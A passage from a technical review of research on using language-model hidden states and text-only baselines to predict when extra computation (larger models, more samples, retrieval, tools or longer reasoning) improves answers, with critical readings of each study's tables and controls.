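The paper's main result is that the router matches the best single option at up to 70% lower cost. Including the cost of reading every problem with all five options, the router reaches 92.1% for $12.56, still 69% less than $40.00. If the problems average 100 tokens, reading all 5,000 of them five times costs about 30 cents at the prices the researchers used.

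A bigger problem is the comparison with high reasoning, which is very expensive for the little accuracy it adds. Switching every problem from high to medium reasoning saves 71% and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy, without a probe. Compared with medium reasoning, the router at λ = 0.2 is 12% cheaper and solves about 15 more of the 5,000 problems. This improvement is real but modest, and it may be slightly overstated because the researchers compared values of λ on the test problems.

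The result at λ = 0, where cost is ignored, is better evidence that the probes are useful. There the router is one percentage point more accurate than the best single option, which is possible only if it identifies at least some of the problems that another option is more likely to solve. A router told which options had answered correctly would reach 95.7%, but part of that advantage would come from selecting answers that were right by luck.

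Routing gained essentially nothing on GSM8K, where the Qwen mathematics model alone got 94.5% right for $0.43 and the router cost $0.47 for the same accuracy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high reasoning and cost about a third less. But this result could easily be luck, because a single problem changes the accuracy by 3.3 points and the probe for high reasoning had ranked AIME problems worse than chance.

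### Why a predicted failure is not yet a gain

Many routers predict only the probability that the small model will fail, and send the problems it is most likely to fail to a larger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried this, sending a problem to gpt-oss at medium reasoning whenever the Qwen model's predicted success was below 0.6. This matched the accuracy of gpt-oss at medium reasoning at 17% lower cost.

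Let p_S and p_L be the success rates of the small and large models on a prompt. The gain from switching is

p_L − p_S = (1 − p_S) − (1 − p_L)

or the small model's failure rate minus the large model's. A router that predicts only the small model's failures ignores the last term. In the dinner example, suppose a larger model gets the seating plan right 90% of the time instead of a third. If we can afford one call to it, a perfect predictor of failure still spends that call on the gift card, and we miss a gain of 0.57 on the seating plan.

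The larger model can also give a wrong answer where the small model gave a correct one. In Ogunade's experiment on African languages, nearly half as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A failure predictor reduces this risk by keeping prompts that the small model almost always gets right on the small model, but it doesn't predict which of the remaining prompts the larger model will get wrong.

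*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbeDirichlet, a router that decides whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model should answer or pass the prompt to GPT-5. ProbeDirichlet averages the hidden states over all the prompt's tokens instead of using only the final token, combines the layers in a weighted average, and applies a linear classifier. This is close to a plain linear probe on a frozen model. During training, the router draws the layer weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive weights that add up to one, to keep the classifier from depending on a few layers. After training, it uses the average weights.

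For questions with a definite answer, the training label is whether the small model was right. For open-ended requests, it is whether GPT-5, acting as judge, scored the small model's answer at least as high as GPT-5's. So only the open-ended labels contain any information about the gain. ProbeDirichlet's average AUROC was 0.69 on the kinds of task it was trained on and 0.65 on others, compared with 0.59 and 0.55 for a small network using a separate text embedding.

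Those rankings saved few calls to GPT-5 when high accuracy was the goal. Wu and colleagues looked at the range in which the system achieves 85% to 95% of GPT-5's advantage over the small model. In that range, ProbeDirichlet kept an average of 18.5% of prompts on the small model for familiar tasks and sent the rest to GPT-5. The best alternative router kept 15.2% on the small model, and choosing prompts at random would keep about 10%.

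They also discuss a question on which both models are marked wrong, so paying for GPT-5 gains nothing. It asks which biome has cold winters and pine forests. Both models choose taiga, but the answer key lists deciduous forest. The key is almost certainly mistaken, since taiga is the usual name for northern conifer forest. Wrong keys like this add noise to any failure predictor's training data by labeling correct answers as failures that no larger model can fix.

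### Better failure prediction, slightly better routing

In *ReLope*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) improve failure prediction for models that answer questions about images, with little extra processing time. They copy one of the model's layers, train an adapter on the copy, and use its output at the last prompt token to predict whether the answer will be correct. The original layer still produces the answer, so training the predictor doesn't change what the model writes. During training, they also add random noise to the adapted state and penalise the predictor for keeping detail about the input that doesn't help it predict correctness. The extra layer increases processing time per prompt by less than 2%, though the predictor has about 30 times as many trainable weights as the probe they compare it with.

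ReLope had the highest AUROC of all the methods tested in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. That comparison probe is itself a small nonlinear network on the unchanged hidden state. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, ReLope raised a Qwen model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. The researchers then sent fixed shares of the 1,145 test questions to GPT-4.1, starting with those the Qwen model seemed least likely to get right. The random column is the accuracy we would expect from choosing those questions by chance:

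| Share sent to GPT-4.1 | Random choice | Comparison probe | ReLope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| 20% | 81.1% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| 40% | 83.5% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| 60% | 85.8% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| 100% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The comparison probe is far better than random choice. When it sends 40% of questions to GPT-4.1, it comes within two points of GPT-4.1 alone and saves 60% of the cost of GPT-4.1 calls. ReLope predicts failures better, but this adds at most 0.6 points. When ReLope sent 20% of questions to GPT-4.1, those 229 calls produced a net gain of only about 78 correct answers. In the rest of the calls, either changing the model made no difference or a newly wrong answer offset a corrected one. Zeng and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't simply follow AUROC, because the larger model can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

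### Choosing among models with another model's hidden state

To estimate the gain, a router also needs to predict whether the large model will succeed, preferably without running it. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) use the last-token hidden state at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose among other models, 11 in RouterBench and 13 in SPROUT, which are both collections of recorded answers. The hidden state describes the prompt, so it can't include anything specific to the models that will answer.

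Their simplest router finds the 100 training prompts with the most similar hidden states and averages each model's recorded quality and cost on them. It then picks the model with the highest quality minus λ times cost. To test it on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers left out one benchmark at a time, trained on the others, and averaged the results over 13 values of λ:

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
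|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each λ | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Router with a text embedding | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Router with the hidden state | 0.701 | 0.773 |

The text embedding comes from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. On unfamiliar tasks, using the embedding was no better than always using one model, while using the hidden state gave a clear improvement.

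Better predictions of which model will succeed account for only part of this. Torti and colleagues tried replacing only the cost estimates of the text-embedding router with those from the hidden state. On RouterBench, this alone produced 89% of the improvement. On SPROUT, it produced only 15%, and replacing the quality estimates produced 89%. (The shares needn't add up to 100%, because the router uses both estimates together.)

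Part of the hidden state's advantage comes from matching prompts by answer format, multiple-choice or free-form. On RouterBench, 99.9% of the similar prompts found with the hidden state had the same format as the test prompt, compared with 76.4% of those found with the text embedding. Limiting the text-embedding router to prompts with the test prompt's format gave it most of the hidden state's advantage on RouterBench, but only about a quarter of it on SPROUT.

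When cost didn't matter (λ = 0), no router beat the best single model on either collection. The routers could save money on unfamiliar tasks, but they couldn't find enough prompts where another model would outperform the best one. Routing was easier in the MATH experiment, where a router did succeed at λ = 0, because its probes were trained on similar problems and used the hidden states of the models that would answer. Torti and colleagues also note that the collections contain only one answer per model and prompt. When the best model fails and another succeeds, the difference may be luck, which no router could predict.

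### Using the first answers instead of the prompt

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) object in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that a predictor like that of Damani and colleagues needs retraining for every new domain, language model, decoding strategy or budget. This is a serious problem for new domains and models. Damani and colleagues took even their test problems for code from the benchmark's official training set, because the official test set has a very different mix of difficulty. The objection is weaker for budgets, because the formula turns a predicted success rate into the gain for any number of samples, and a predicted list of marginal gains covers every budget up to its length.

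Jacobson and colleagues instead draw a first batch of answers, score them with a reward model, and use the scores to decide whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. They convert each score to a number u, the share of the model's possible answers to that prompt that would score lower. If the best answer so far is at u, then N more answers raise the best by an average of

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

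The expected improvement from ten more answers is 0.41 if the best so far is at 0.5, but only 0.04 if it is at 0.9. The system draws a second batch if this improvement is worth more than the computation and waiting time the batch is expected to take. It estimates the waiting time from how long the first batch took, so it is less likely to continue when the server is busy.

This method still requires some training. The system can't measure u directly, so it estimates u from the first batch's scores, using a model trained on other prompts. The researchers fitted a separate model for each of 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. Each fit used 48,000 scored answers, 960 for each of 50 prompts. That is far fewer than the 1.92 million in the mathematics experiment, but each new language model requires new data.

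In simulations that counted only the number of answers, the method matched the average u of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers. Knowing u exactly would have saved 25.0%, and drawing answers one at a time could save up to 48.75%. When the simulations also counted waiting time, the saving ranged from nothing to 28%, depending on how much waiting mattered and how much longer large batches took.

We can't directly compare the 10.1% with the 0–10% that Damani and colleagues saved on chat. Before any sampling, the expected u of the best of N answers is N/(N + 1) for every prompt, so a predictor that reads only the prompt can't find prompts with a larger expected gain in u. In reward points, the gain differs between prompts because some prompts' answers vary more than others', but converting to u removes this difference. Jacobson and colleagues did not test a prompt-based predictor on their data.

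The two methods could be combined. A probe could set the size of the first batch, or skip prompts that look hopeless, and the first scores could then correct the probe's mistakes. For example, a coding problem with a predicted success rate of 1% would still get a few samples, but repeated failures would lower the estimate long before the problem had received 100 samples.

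## With-and-without comparisons for retrieval and longer reasoning

The best-of-k formula doesn't apply to retrieved documents or longer reasoning, so researchers have to measure the gain by having the model answer each training question with and without the aid. A predictor must then predict the difference in quality for a new question before the model starts its answer.

### Retrieved passages often change little

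Dado and colleagues used this design for factual questions. Two models, Falcon3-10B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question without passages and then with five 100-word passages from Wikipedia. The passages came from either BM25, a search method that matches the words of the question and gives rare words more weight, or E5, which compares text embeddings. The researchers took the questions from NQ-Open, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. From each collection, they used 24,000 questions for training, 6,000 for choosing settings and 3,600 for testing.

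They scored answers in three ways: by how close the answer's embedding is to the reference answer's (the E5 score), by a model that reads both answers together and rates their similarity, and by whether the reference implies the answer. The label is the log-ratio of the two answers' scores, with and without the intervention.

For Falcon3 with BM25, the average gain was positive on all three collections, but many gains were close to zero. On HotpotQA, the retrieved passages made the answer worse for more than 30% of questions. For Llama with BM25, it is unclear whether retrieval helped on average. On NQ-Open, the passages raised the average E5 score from 0.795 to 0.803 but lowered the average entailment score from 0.439 to 0.329.

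### The Internal Prober

Dado and colleagues call the two-adapter predictor described earlier the Internal Prober. The model processes the question alone with one adapter, then the question and the five passages with the other. After each pass, three linear heads convert the final hidden state into positive numbers, one for each way of scoring answers. For each scoring method, the log-ratio of the numbers from the two passes is the predicted gain. Training minimises the squared error of all three gains together.

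The table shows how well each predictor's forecasts correlate with the measured gains on NQ-Open, for Falcon3 with BM25 and the E5 score.

| Predictor | What it uses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the question's words | Question | 0.141 |
| Two other word statistics | Question | 0.120, 0.125 |
| Six statistics of the search scores | Search results | 0.108–0.199 |
| Agreement with a stronger ranking method | Search results | 0.255 |
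| Trained text model | Question, passages | 0.450 |
| **Internal Prober** | Question, passages | 0.530 |
| Change in entailment by the passages | Passages, both answers | 0.214 |
| Drop in the model's uncertainty | Both answers | 0.419 |
| Trained text model | Also the answer without passages | 0.538 |
| Trained text model | Also the answer with passages | 0.576 |
| Trained text model | Also both answers | 0.713 |

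The Internal Prober's forecasts have a correlation of 0.53 with measured gains, so they account for about 28% of the variance. Forecasts from the text model that sees the same question and passages account for 20%, and those from the text model that also sees both answers account for 51%. The Internal Prober beat the text model that sees no answers in all 36 combinations of model, search method, question collection and score. However, the Internal Prober adapts a far larger network, so this result doesn't show that its advantage comes from using the same model that will write the answer.

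Dado and colleagues write that the Internal Prober also beats the text models that see one answer, but their results mostly contradict this. The text model that sees the answer without passages beat the prober in 29 of the 36 combinations and tied it in one. Since these answers are short, writing one and then deciding whether to use the passages is a serious alternative to probing.

An ablation on TriviaQA also suggests that the start of the answer is very informative. The researchers had Falcon3 generate the first few tokens of both answers before reading the hidden states. The correlation rose most over the first few tokens and levelled off at about eight, close to that of the text model given both full answers. Eight tokens can be most or all of an answer to a trivia question, so by then the predictor often has access to the answer itself.

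Dado and colleagues also tried adapters of several sizes, in all layers or only the last 12 or 20, and found that adapting every layer worked best. Every setting they list includes adapters, so the results can't show how well the gain can be predicted from a frozen model's hidden state.

### Using passages only when they should help

The researchers then used the passages only on questions with a predicted gain in E5 score above zero. The table shows the average quality of Falcon3's answers with BM25, as judged by GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1.

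| Policy | NQ-Open | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use passages | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always use passages | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| Text model, no answers | 0.491 | 0.519 | 0.765 |
| Text model, both answers | 0.492 | 0.513 | 0.773 |
| Internal Prober | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| Perfect choice | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

The Internal Prober improved on always using the passages by 0.024, 0.005 and 0.018, though the difference on HotpotQA was not statistically significant. It also chose better than the text model that sees both answers, despite its lower correlation with the gain. Dado and colleagues suggest that learning three scores at once made it more robust. The text model may also have learned quirks of the E5 score that GPT-4o doesn't share. On NQ-Open, the text model's correlation was well above the Internal Prober's for the E5 score (0.713 to 0.530), but only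 slightly above it for entailment (0.503 to 0.484).

When search is better, there is less to gain from choosing whether to use the retrieved passages. Dado and colleagues also scored each policy on the measure its predictor was trained to predict. With BM25, the Internal Prober closed on average about 28% of the gap between the better fixed policy (always or never using passages) and a perfect choice. With E5, which finds better passages, it closed about 12%.

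This kind of selective retrieval can improve answers, but it isn't a way to save computation. It doesn't save any searches, because the system must find the passages before the Internal Prober can process them. Dado and colleagues report that the method avoids 82–95% of the token-generation work, but their baseline writes two answers, one with the passages and one without. A system that always uses the passages writes only one. The Internal Prober also processes 500 words of passages with an adapter, and if it selects them, the unadapted model has to process them again. For short answers, this takes more arithmetic than always using the passages.

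### Deciding before the search

A predictor has to work from the question alone to avoid the search as well. The word statistics in the first table use only the question, and they were nearly useless. Dado and colleagues didn't test a predictor that uses only the hidden state at the end of the question.

Researchers who study tool use have come closer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* covers 18 kinds of task, including arithmetic with small or very large numbers, questions about famous or invented facts, and tracing short or long programs by hand. For each of six frozen models, a linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model would fail without a tool. Each probe was trained on 900 tasks and had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 on 2,250 others. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes failure easier to predict, but the AUROC was still at least 0.83 within each of the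 three difficulty levels.

The researchers then used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

The label, however, comes only from the run without the tool. It measures the gain only if the tool always leads to a right answer, because then

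gain(x) = 1 − q_A(x)

where q_A is the success rate without the tool. This benchmark comes fairly close to that condition, since the researchers supply a suitable tool for every task. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B got only 79.5% of tasks right with the tools available, so some failures remain that the tools don't fix. The condition is less plausible for a real search engine, which may find nothing useful.

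In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) also define the need for a tool by what a model can do alone. They ran each of four models ten times on each question without tools, and labelled the question as needing a tool for that model if any of the ten answers was wrong. A question that a model gets right 93% of the time therefore has about an even chance of being labelled as needing a tool, although a perfect tool would raise the model's success rate by only 7 percentage points.

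Cheng and colleagues' linear probes worked better on 4,000 arithmetic problems than on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions that tests for common misconceptions. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On arithmetic, it exceeded 0.4 across many middle and late layers for most of the models, but on TruthfulQA far fewer combinations of layer and token reached that level. They also ran the models with a calculator or search engine available, but used those runs to see whether the model called the tool, not how much it improved the answer.

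### Whether the passages are good enough

The probes for tool use estimate output quality without the aid. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) probes whether the retrieved text contains what the model needs to answer, which is closer to estimating quality with the aid.

They took 2,391 questions from the same three families of datasets as Dado and colleagues and replaced names with invented ones, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each question appears in three prompts with five documents each. In one prompt, a single document gives the answer. In another, none does. In the third, two documents give different answers. A logistic regression reads one layer at the last prompt token of a frozen model and predicts which kind of prompt it is. (It uses either the hidden state or the output of the feed-forward step, whichever did better on validation data.)

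Across 16 models with between 90 million and 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The probe usually worked best on layers near the middle of the model. Most of the models did little better than chance when the prompt told them to refuse if the evidence was missing and to point out conflicts. For gpt-oss-20b, though, the best such prompt scored 0.82, the same as the probe.

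A probe could identify the third kind of prompt without detecting that the answers disagree. The researchers made the conflicting document by copying the original and changing the answer, so this prompt contains two nearly identical documents, and the probe could be recognising the repetition. Huq and colleagues' simple word-count classifier scored only 0.36, but it can't compare one document with another, so its low score doesn't rule this out.

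Accuracy was also lower when the question came before the documents instead of after them. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell from 84% with five documents to 72% with twenty, even when the researchers trained a new probe for each number of documents. On RAGTruth, which has more natural examples but no separate label for conflicts, four of the probes were right 84% to 92% of the time without further training. But their F1 scores, averaged equally over the two classes, were only 0.63 to 0.65, so the probes probably did much worse on the rarer class.

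For these invented facts, knowing whether the documents contain the answer is nearly enough to predict how much they can help, because the model has no other source for the answer. With ordinary questions, the gain is zero if the model can already answer correctly without the documents. The model may also fail to use a document that contains the answer, or may interpret it incorrectly.

### Thinking or answering directly

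Many recent models can answer directly or reason at length first. The gain from reasoning varies a lot between models and tasks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that reasoning improved GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and by 50.3% on FRAMES, where questions require several facts. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 9.8% and 15.9%. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks about the individual characters in a text. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks it had nearly mastered, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when it had one worked example.

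Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, tested whether they could use existing confidence measures to choose between the two modes before the model had generated any reasoning. They used three DeepSeek-R1-distilled models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. To make a model answer directly, they put a fake thought in the prompt ("Okay, I think I have finished thinking.") and closed the reasoning section.

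Researchers had developed most of these measures to decide when to stop a chain of reasoning already under way. Some ask a model a question, such as how confident it is or whether the problem needs slow thinking. Three use internal signals. One uses a small nonlinear network to predict, from the hidden state after the fake thought, whether the answer will be correct. The other two use the model's output probabilities, either for a short trial answer or at the point where the answer would begin.

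For the 7-billion-parameter model, the table compares the hidden-state network with the model's stated confidence. GPQA is a set of 198 very hard science questions.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 92.3% | 93.0% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Always answer directly | 87.6% | 78.0% | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| Stated confidence | 89.5% | 82.6% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Tokens saved | 59% | 57% | 45% | 52% |
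| Hidden-state network | 91.6% | 92.2% | 46.7% | 47.0% |
| Tokens saved | 17% | 4% | 27% | 3% |

The network seems to keep accuracy high, but mostly because it rarely skips the reasoning. Choosing modes at random, with the same average number of tokens, would score about 91.3% on GSM8K, 92.3% on MATH-500 and 46.6% on GPQA. The network's advantage on AIME is larger but rests on a handful of problems. (For MATH-500, the paper prints a saving of 27.5%, but its token counts give 4%.)

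This model's best result came from using the uncertainty of its output probabilities, which saved 21% of the tokens on GPQA with no loss of accuracy, but only about 6% on MATH-500. Methods based on internal signals did better than prompting a model with questions, but none was reliably best. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the hidden-state network had the highest AUROC on AIME, 0.72, but it didn't consistently lead on the 7-billion-parameter model or on other datasets. These results somewhat overstate how well the internal methods perform, because Tan and colleagues picked each method's threshold by hand to show its best performance.

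For the 32-billion-parameter model, the "direct" and normal modes offered almost no real choice, because the model often kept reasoning after the fake thought. On AIME, it wrote 25% more tokens in the "direct" mode than in the normal one.

The hidden state may still contain information about the gain from reasoning despite these weak results, because none of the methods was trained to predict that gain. The network was trained to recognise correct answers from hidden states partway through real reasoning, but here it was applied to a state that followed a fake thought.

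### Training on both modes

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkSwitcher*, trained a predictor for this choice. They sampled eight answers per training problem in each mode and measured both success rates. A network with five linear layers and nonlinear steps between them takes an embedding of the question from the frozen reasoning model and predicts both rates, ŷ_S for short reasoning and ŷ_L for long. The loss is

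½[(ŷ_S − y_S)² + (ŷ_L − y_L)²] + λ[(ŷ_L − ŷ_S) − (y_L − y_S)]²

where y_S and y_L are the measured rates. The last term is the squared error of the gain, and λ sets its weight. The system uses long reasoning when the predicted gain exceeds a threshold.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6% accuracy with long reasoning, using about 7,600 tokens per problem, and 46.0% with short reasoning, using about 1,100. ThinkSwitcher, which uses a predictor to choose between the two for each problem, averaged 62.8% with about 5,400 tokens. Choosing at random with the same average token use would get about 58.3%, so the predictor added about 4.5 percentage points.

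The predictor beat the random mixture within every benchmark, so its advantage didn't come only from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. The advantage was less than one point on GSM8K and MATH-500 but about four points or more on the harder sets. Long reasoning on AIME 2024 took almost 11,000 tokens per problem and failed nearly half the time. Many of the tokens the predictor saved there were probably on problems that neither mode could solve.

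Liang and colleagues also tested whether training on the gain helps. They measured the area between the predictor's curve of accuracy against tokens and the line for random mixtures. It was 167 without the gain term, 199 with λ = 1 and 166 with λ = 2. This is modest support for including the gain in the loss, since doubling its weight removed the benefit and they report no margin of error. More accurate labels helped about as much. Using eight answers per mode instead of one raised the area from about 174 to 199, and using sixteen added little more.

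### Has anyone fitted a plain linear probe to the gain?

*Self-Route* (2025) uses a linear function of a hidden state to choose between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. But it reads the state after the model has written a short preliminary output, rather than at the end of the prompt, and it is trained to predict only whether the answer with short reasoning is correct. The table compares the predictors in this section.

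| Study | Predictor | Frozen model | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dado and colleagues | Linear heads with adapters | No | Gain from passages |
| Liang and colleagues | Five-layer network | Yes | Success in both modes, and the gain |
| Tan and colleagues | Small nonlinear network | Yes | Correctness of an answer |
| *Self-Route* | Linear | Yes | Success with short reasoning |
| *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* | Linear | Yes | Failure without a tool |
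| Cheng and colleagues | Linear | Yes | Any failure in ten runs without a tool |
| Huq and colleagues | Linear | Yes | Whether the documents suffice |

Some of these studies train plain linear probes on a frozen model, but none trains one to predict the gain from retrieval or reasoning directly, and no other published study appears to have done so. The predictors trained on the gain use adapters or a nonlinear network.

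Either group that has measured gains could run the missing experiment with little extra work. Liang and colleagues could replace their network with ridge regression on the same embeddings and labels. Dado and colleagues could train their linear heads without the adapters, which would show how much of the 0.53 correlation depends on changing the model. They could also train a head on the question's hidden state alone. If that predicted the gain well, a system could decide whether to search without running the search first.

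## Comparisons with predictors that never see the hidden state

A model computes the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the prompt's text, so a probe might succeed just by recognising the kind of question. In the dinner example, anyone can distinguish the sum from the gift card request by reading them. To measure what the hidden state adds, researchers train a second predictor on the same labels, using only the text or a few facts about it, and compare it with the probe.

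The evidence we need depends on the claim. Good predictions on new prompts are enough to show that answer quality is predictable, regardless of what the predictor uses as input. Showing that the hidden state contains information about this particular model requires a probe that beats both predictors that use only the text and probes on other models given the same text. Showing that the model uses this information when it answers requires altering the hidden state and finding that the answers change.

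If a text-only predictor does as well as a probe, it is often the better tool for allocating computation, because it also works for closed models and can use one text encoder for a pool of models.

### What each control tests

| Control | What it uses | What it might explain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | One number | Longer prompts tend to be harder or easier |
| Word counts | How often each word occurs | Topic and stock phrases |
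| Difficulty features | Facts such as the number of steps in a problem | Complexity |
| Text encoder | A vector from a separate network | Topic, style and some general knowledge |
| Another model's hidden state | A vector from a similar language model | What language models in general find hard |
| The model's output probabilities | Its chances for the first token | Uncertainty already present in the output |

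Word-count predictors usually use TF-IDF, which counts each word in the prompt and gives less weight to words that occur in many prompts. Output probabilities are a different kind of control because the model computes them from the hidden state. Comparing a probe with them tests whether the probe adds any information to what the model already outputs.

### Removing prompt length

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Carlo Di Cicco tested whether a probe was just measuring prompt length. Qwen3-4B wrote one program for each of 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and 178 of the programs passed their tests.

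| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with the linear effect of length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries across the training tasks, with the number of prompt tokens n as the input. The line's prediction for entry j is aⱼ + bⱼn, and the new probe uses only what is left:

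hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼn)

Three nonlinear models that used only the length scored between 0.642 and 0.657, so fitting a curve instead of a straight line improves the predictions little. Length therefore explains only a small part of the probe's success.

The probe's predictions could still depend on topic or difficulty after this correction for prompt length. Suppose one 300-token prompt asks for a program to reverse a list, and another of the same length asks for the shortest route through a network of roads that open and close. The method subtracts the same amounts from both hidden states, so every difference between them remains. The 444 tasks are labeled easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco didn't check how well these labels predict success or whether the probe works within each group.

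Di Cicco cut every program off at 1,024 tokens, so a task that needs a longer program fails even if the model could have solved it. The probe may also be partly predicting which tasks need long programs, and controlling for prompt length does not rule that out.

### Word counts

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with both word counts and length. On LiveCodeBench, where they predicted whether at least one of five programs would pass, the AUROCs for three of the models were:

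| Model | Linear probe | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

With 341 test tasks, a difference of 0.02 could easily be noise, so the probe and the word counts perform about equally well for the DeepSeek model. Even for the other two models, word counts achieve most of the probe's performance. LiveCodeBench draws on several contest sites, and each site's stock phrases may indicate how hard its problems are. Word counts would probably also have been a much stronger baseline than length for Di Cicco's probe.

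In mathematics, the hidden state has a clearer advantage. On the AMC problems, the probes' predictions had Spearman correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates, compared with 0.25 to 0.47 for word counts and 0.19 to 0.30 for length. But each predictor had only 640 training problems, and a word-count model has to learn what every word implies from those alone. The hidden state comes from a network already trained on a large amount of text, so a pretrained text encoder would be a fairer comparison.

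In one case, length beat the linear probe: for single answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, length scored 0.73 and the probe 0.68, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. However, the 30 AIME problems again count for a third of each average.

### Difficulty features

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small language models to write the conclusion that follows from a list of premises. They built the problems from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 topics. In tests of transfer, a predictor that used four difficulty features, including the number of premises, the depth of the argument and the length of the prompt, beat every probe that read the hidden state before the answer. They give no scores for this comparison.

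A likely reason is that a probe fitted to the thousands of entries in a hidden state also picks up incidental features of the training problems, while a count of premises means the same thing in a new problem. Features like the premise count are easy to define for artificial logic problems, but most requests to a chat model have no premises to count.

Kazei used a cruder measure of difficulty, dividing 784 factual questions into three categories: well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62%, 33% and 20% of these correctly. Kazei compared probes with four baselines: word counts, simple text features, those features plus the subject area, and all of these plus the category. At predicting whether the model would answer correctly, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline. Among the obscure questions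 alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate.

The probe's advantage varies greatly between models. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it beat the best baseline by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Margins of a point or two mean little here, because Kazei reports the best of up to 29 layers. The advantage was small even for the larger Qwen model, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests that training might explain it, since Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. Most of the probe's advantage on Llama remained when Kazei left refusals out of the test.

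Kazei's baselines don't include a text encoder, however, and a text encoder can be much stronger than word counts.

### A separate text encoder

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an OpenAI text encoder to turn each question into 3,072 numbers, then fitted a logistic regression on those numbers to predict each model's success. Both this predictor and the hidden-state direction were trained on trivia questions. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

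| Test questions | Text encoder | Hidden-state direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text encoder did slightly better than the hidden-state direction on familiar questions, but the hidden-state direction did better in 25 of 30 comparisons on new kinds of question. Four of the five exceptions were on GSM8K, where neither method was much better than guessing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain information about its own competence that is not in the meaning of the question.

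The two predictors differ in fitting method as well as input, because the text encoder feeds a logistic regression while the hidden-state direction is a difference of two averages. Logistic regression can fit the training questions more closely, and a difference of averages can hold up better when the questions change, as it did for recognising unanswerable questions. Either difference in performance could therefore come partly from the fitting method. Running both methods on both inputs would settle this without new answers from the models.

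The encoder may also have less world knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter language model was probably trained on more text about obscure cities than a text encoder was, and that would help it predict any model's success, including its own.

Even much simpler encoders can recover a lot of information. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) represented place names by averaging fixed word vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears. A linear model on these averages explained 50% to 59% of the variance in the places' coordinates, compared with 88% to 91% for the hidden states of Llama-2 models. The paper didn't test predictions of success, but if a trivia probe mostly tracks how famous the subject is, fixed vectors might achieve much of its accuracy.

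Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict reward scores using only a text encoder with fewer than half a billion parameters. Their predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average reward with one reward model. Part of this comes from telling apart chat, coding, mathematics and instruction-following prompts. Within these categories, the predictions explained 19% to 50% of the variance.

The difference between two models' predictions is also a text-only baseline for gain. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used it to choose among five models, and it beat always using the same model at every cost level they tried. It did about as well as knowing each prompt's category and using the best model for that category, and sometimes better. They did not compare it with predictors that use hidden states. A hidden-state probe that predicts the gain from switching models should have to beat this baseline,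 which needs only a small extra network and no access to the models' activations.

### Another model's hidden state

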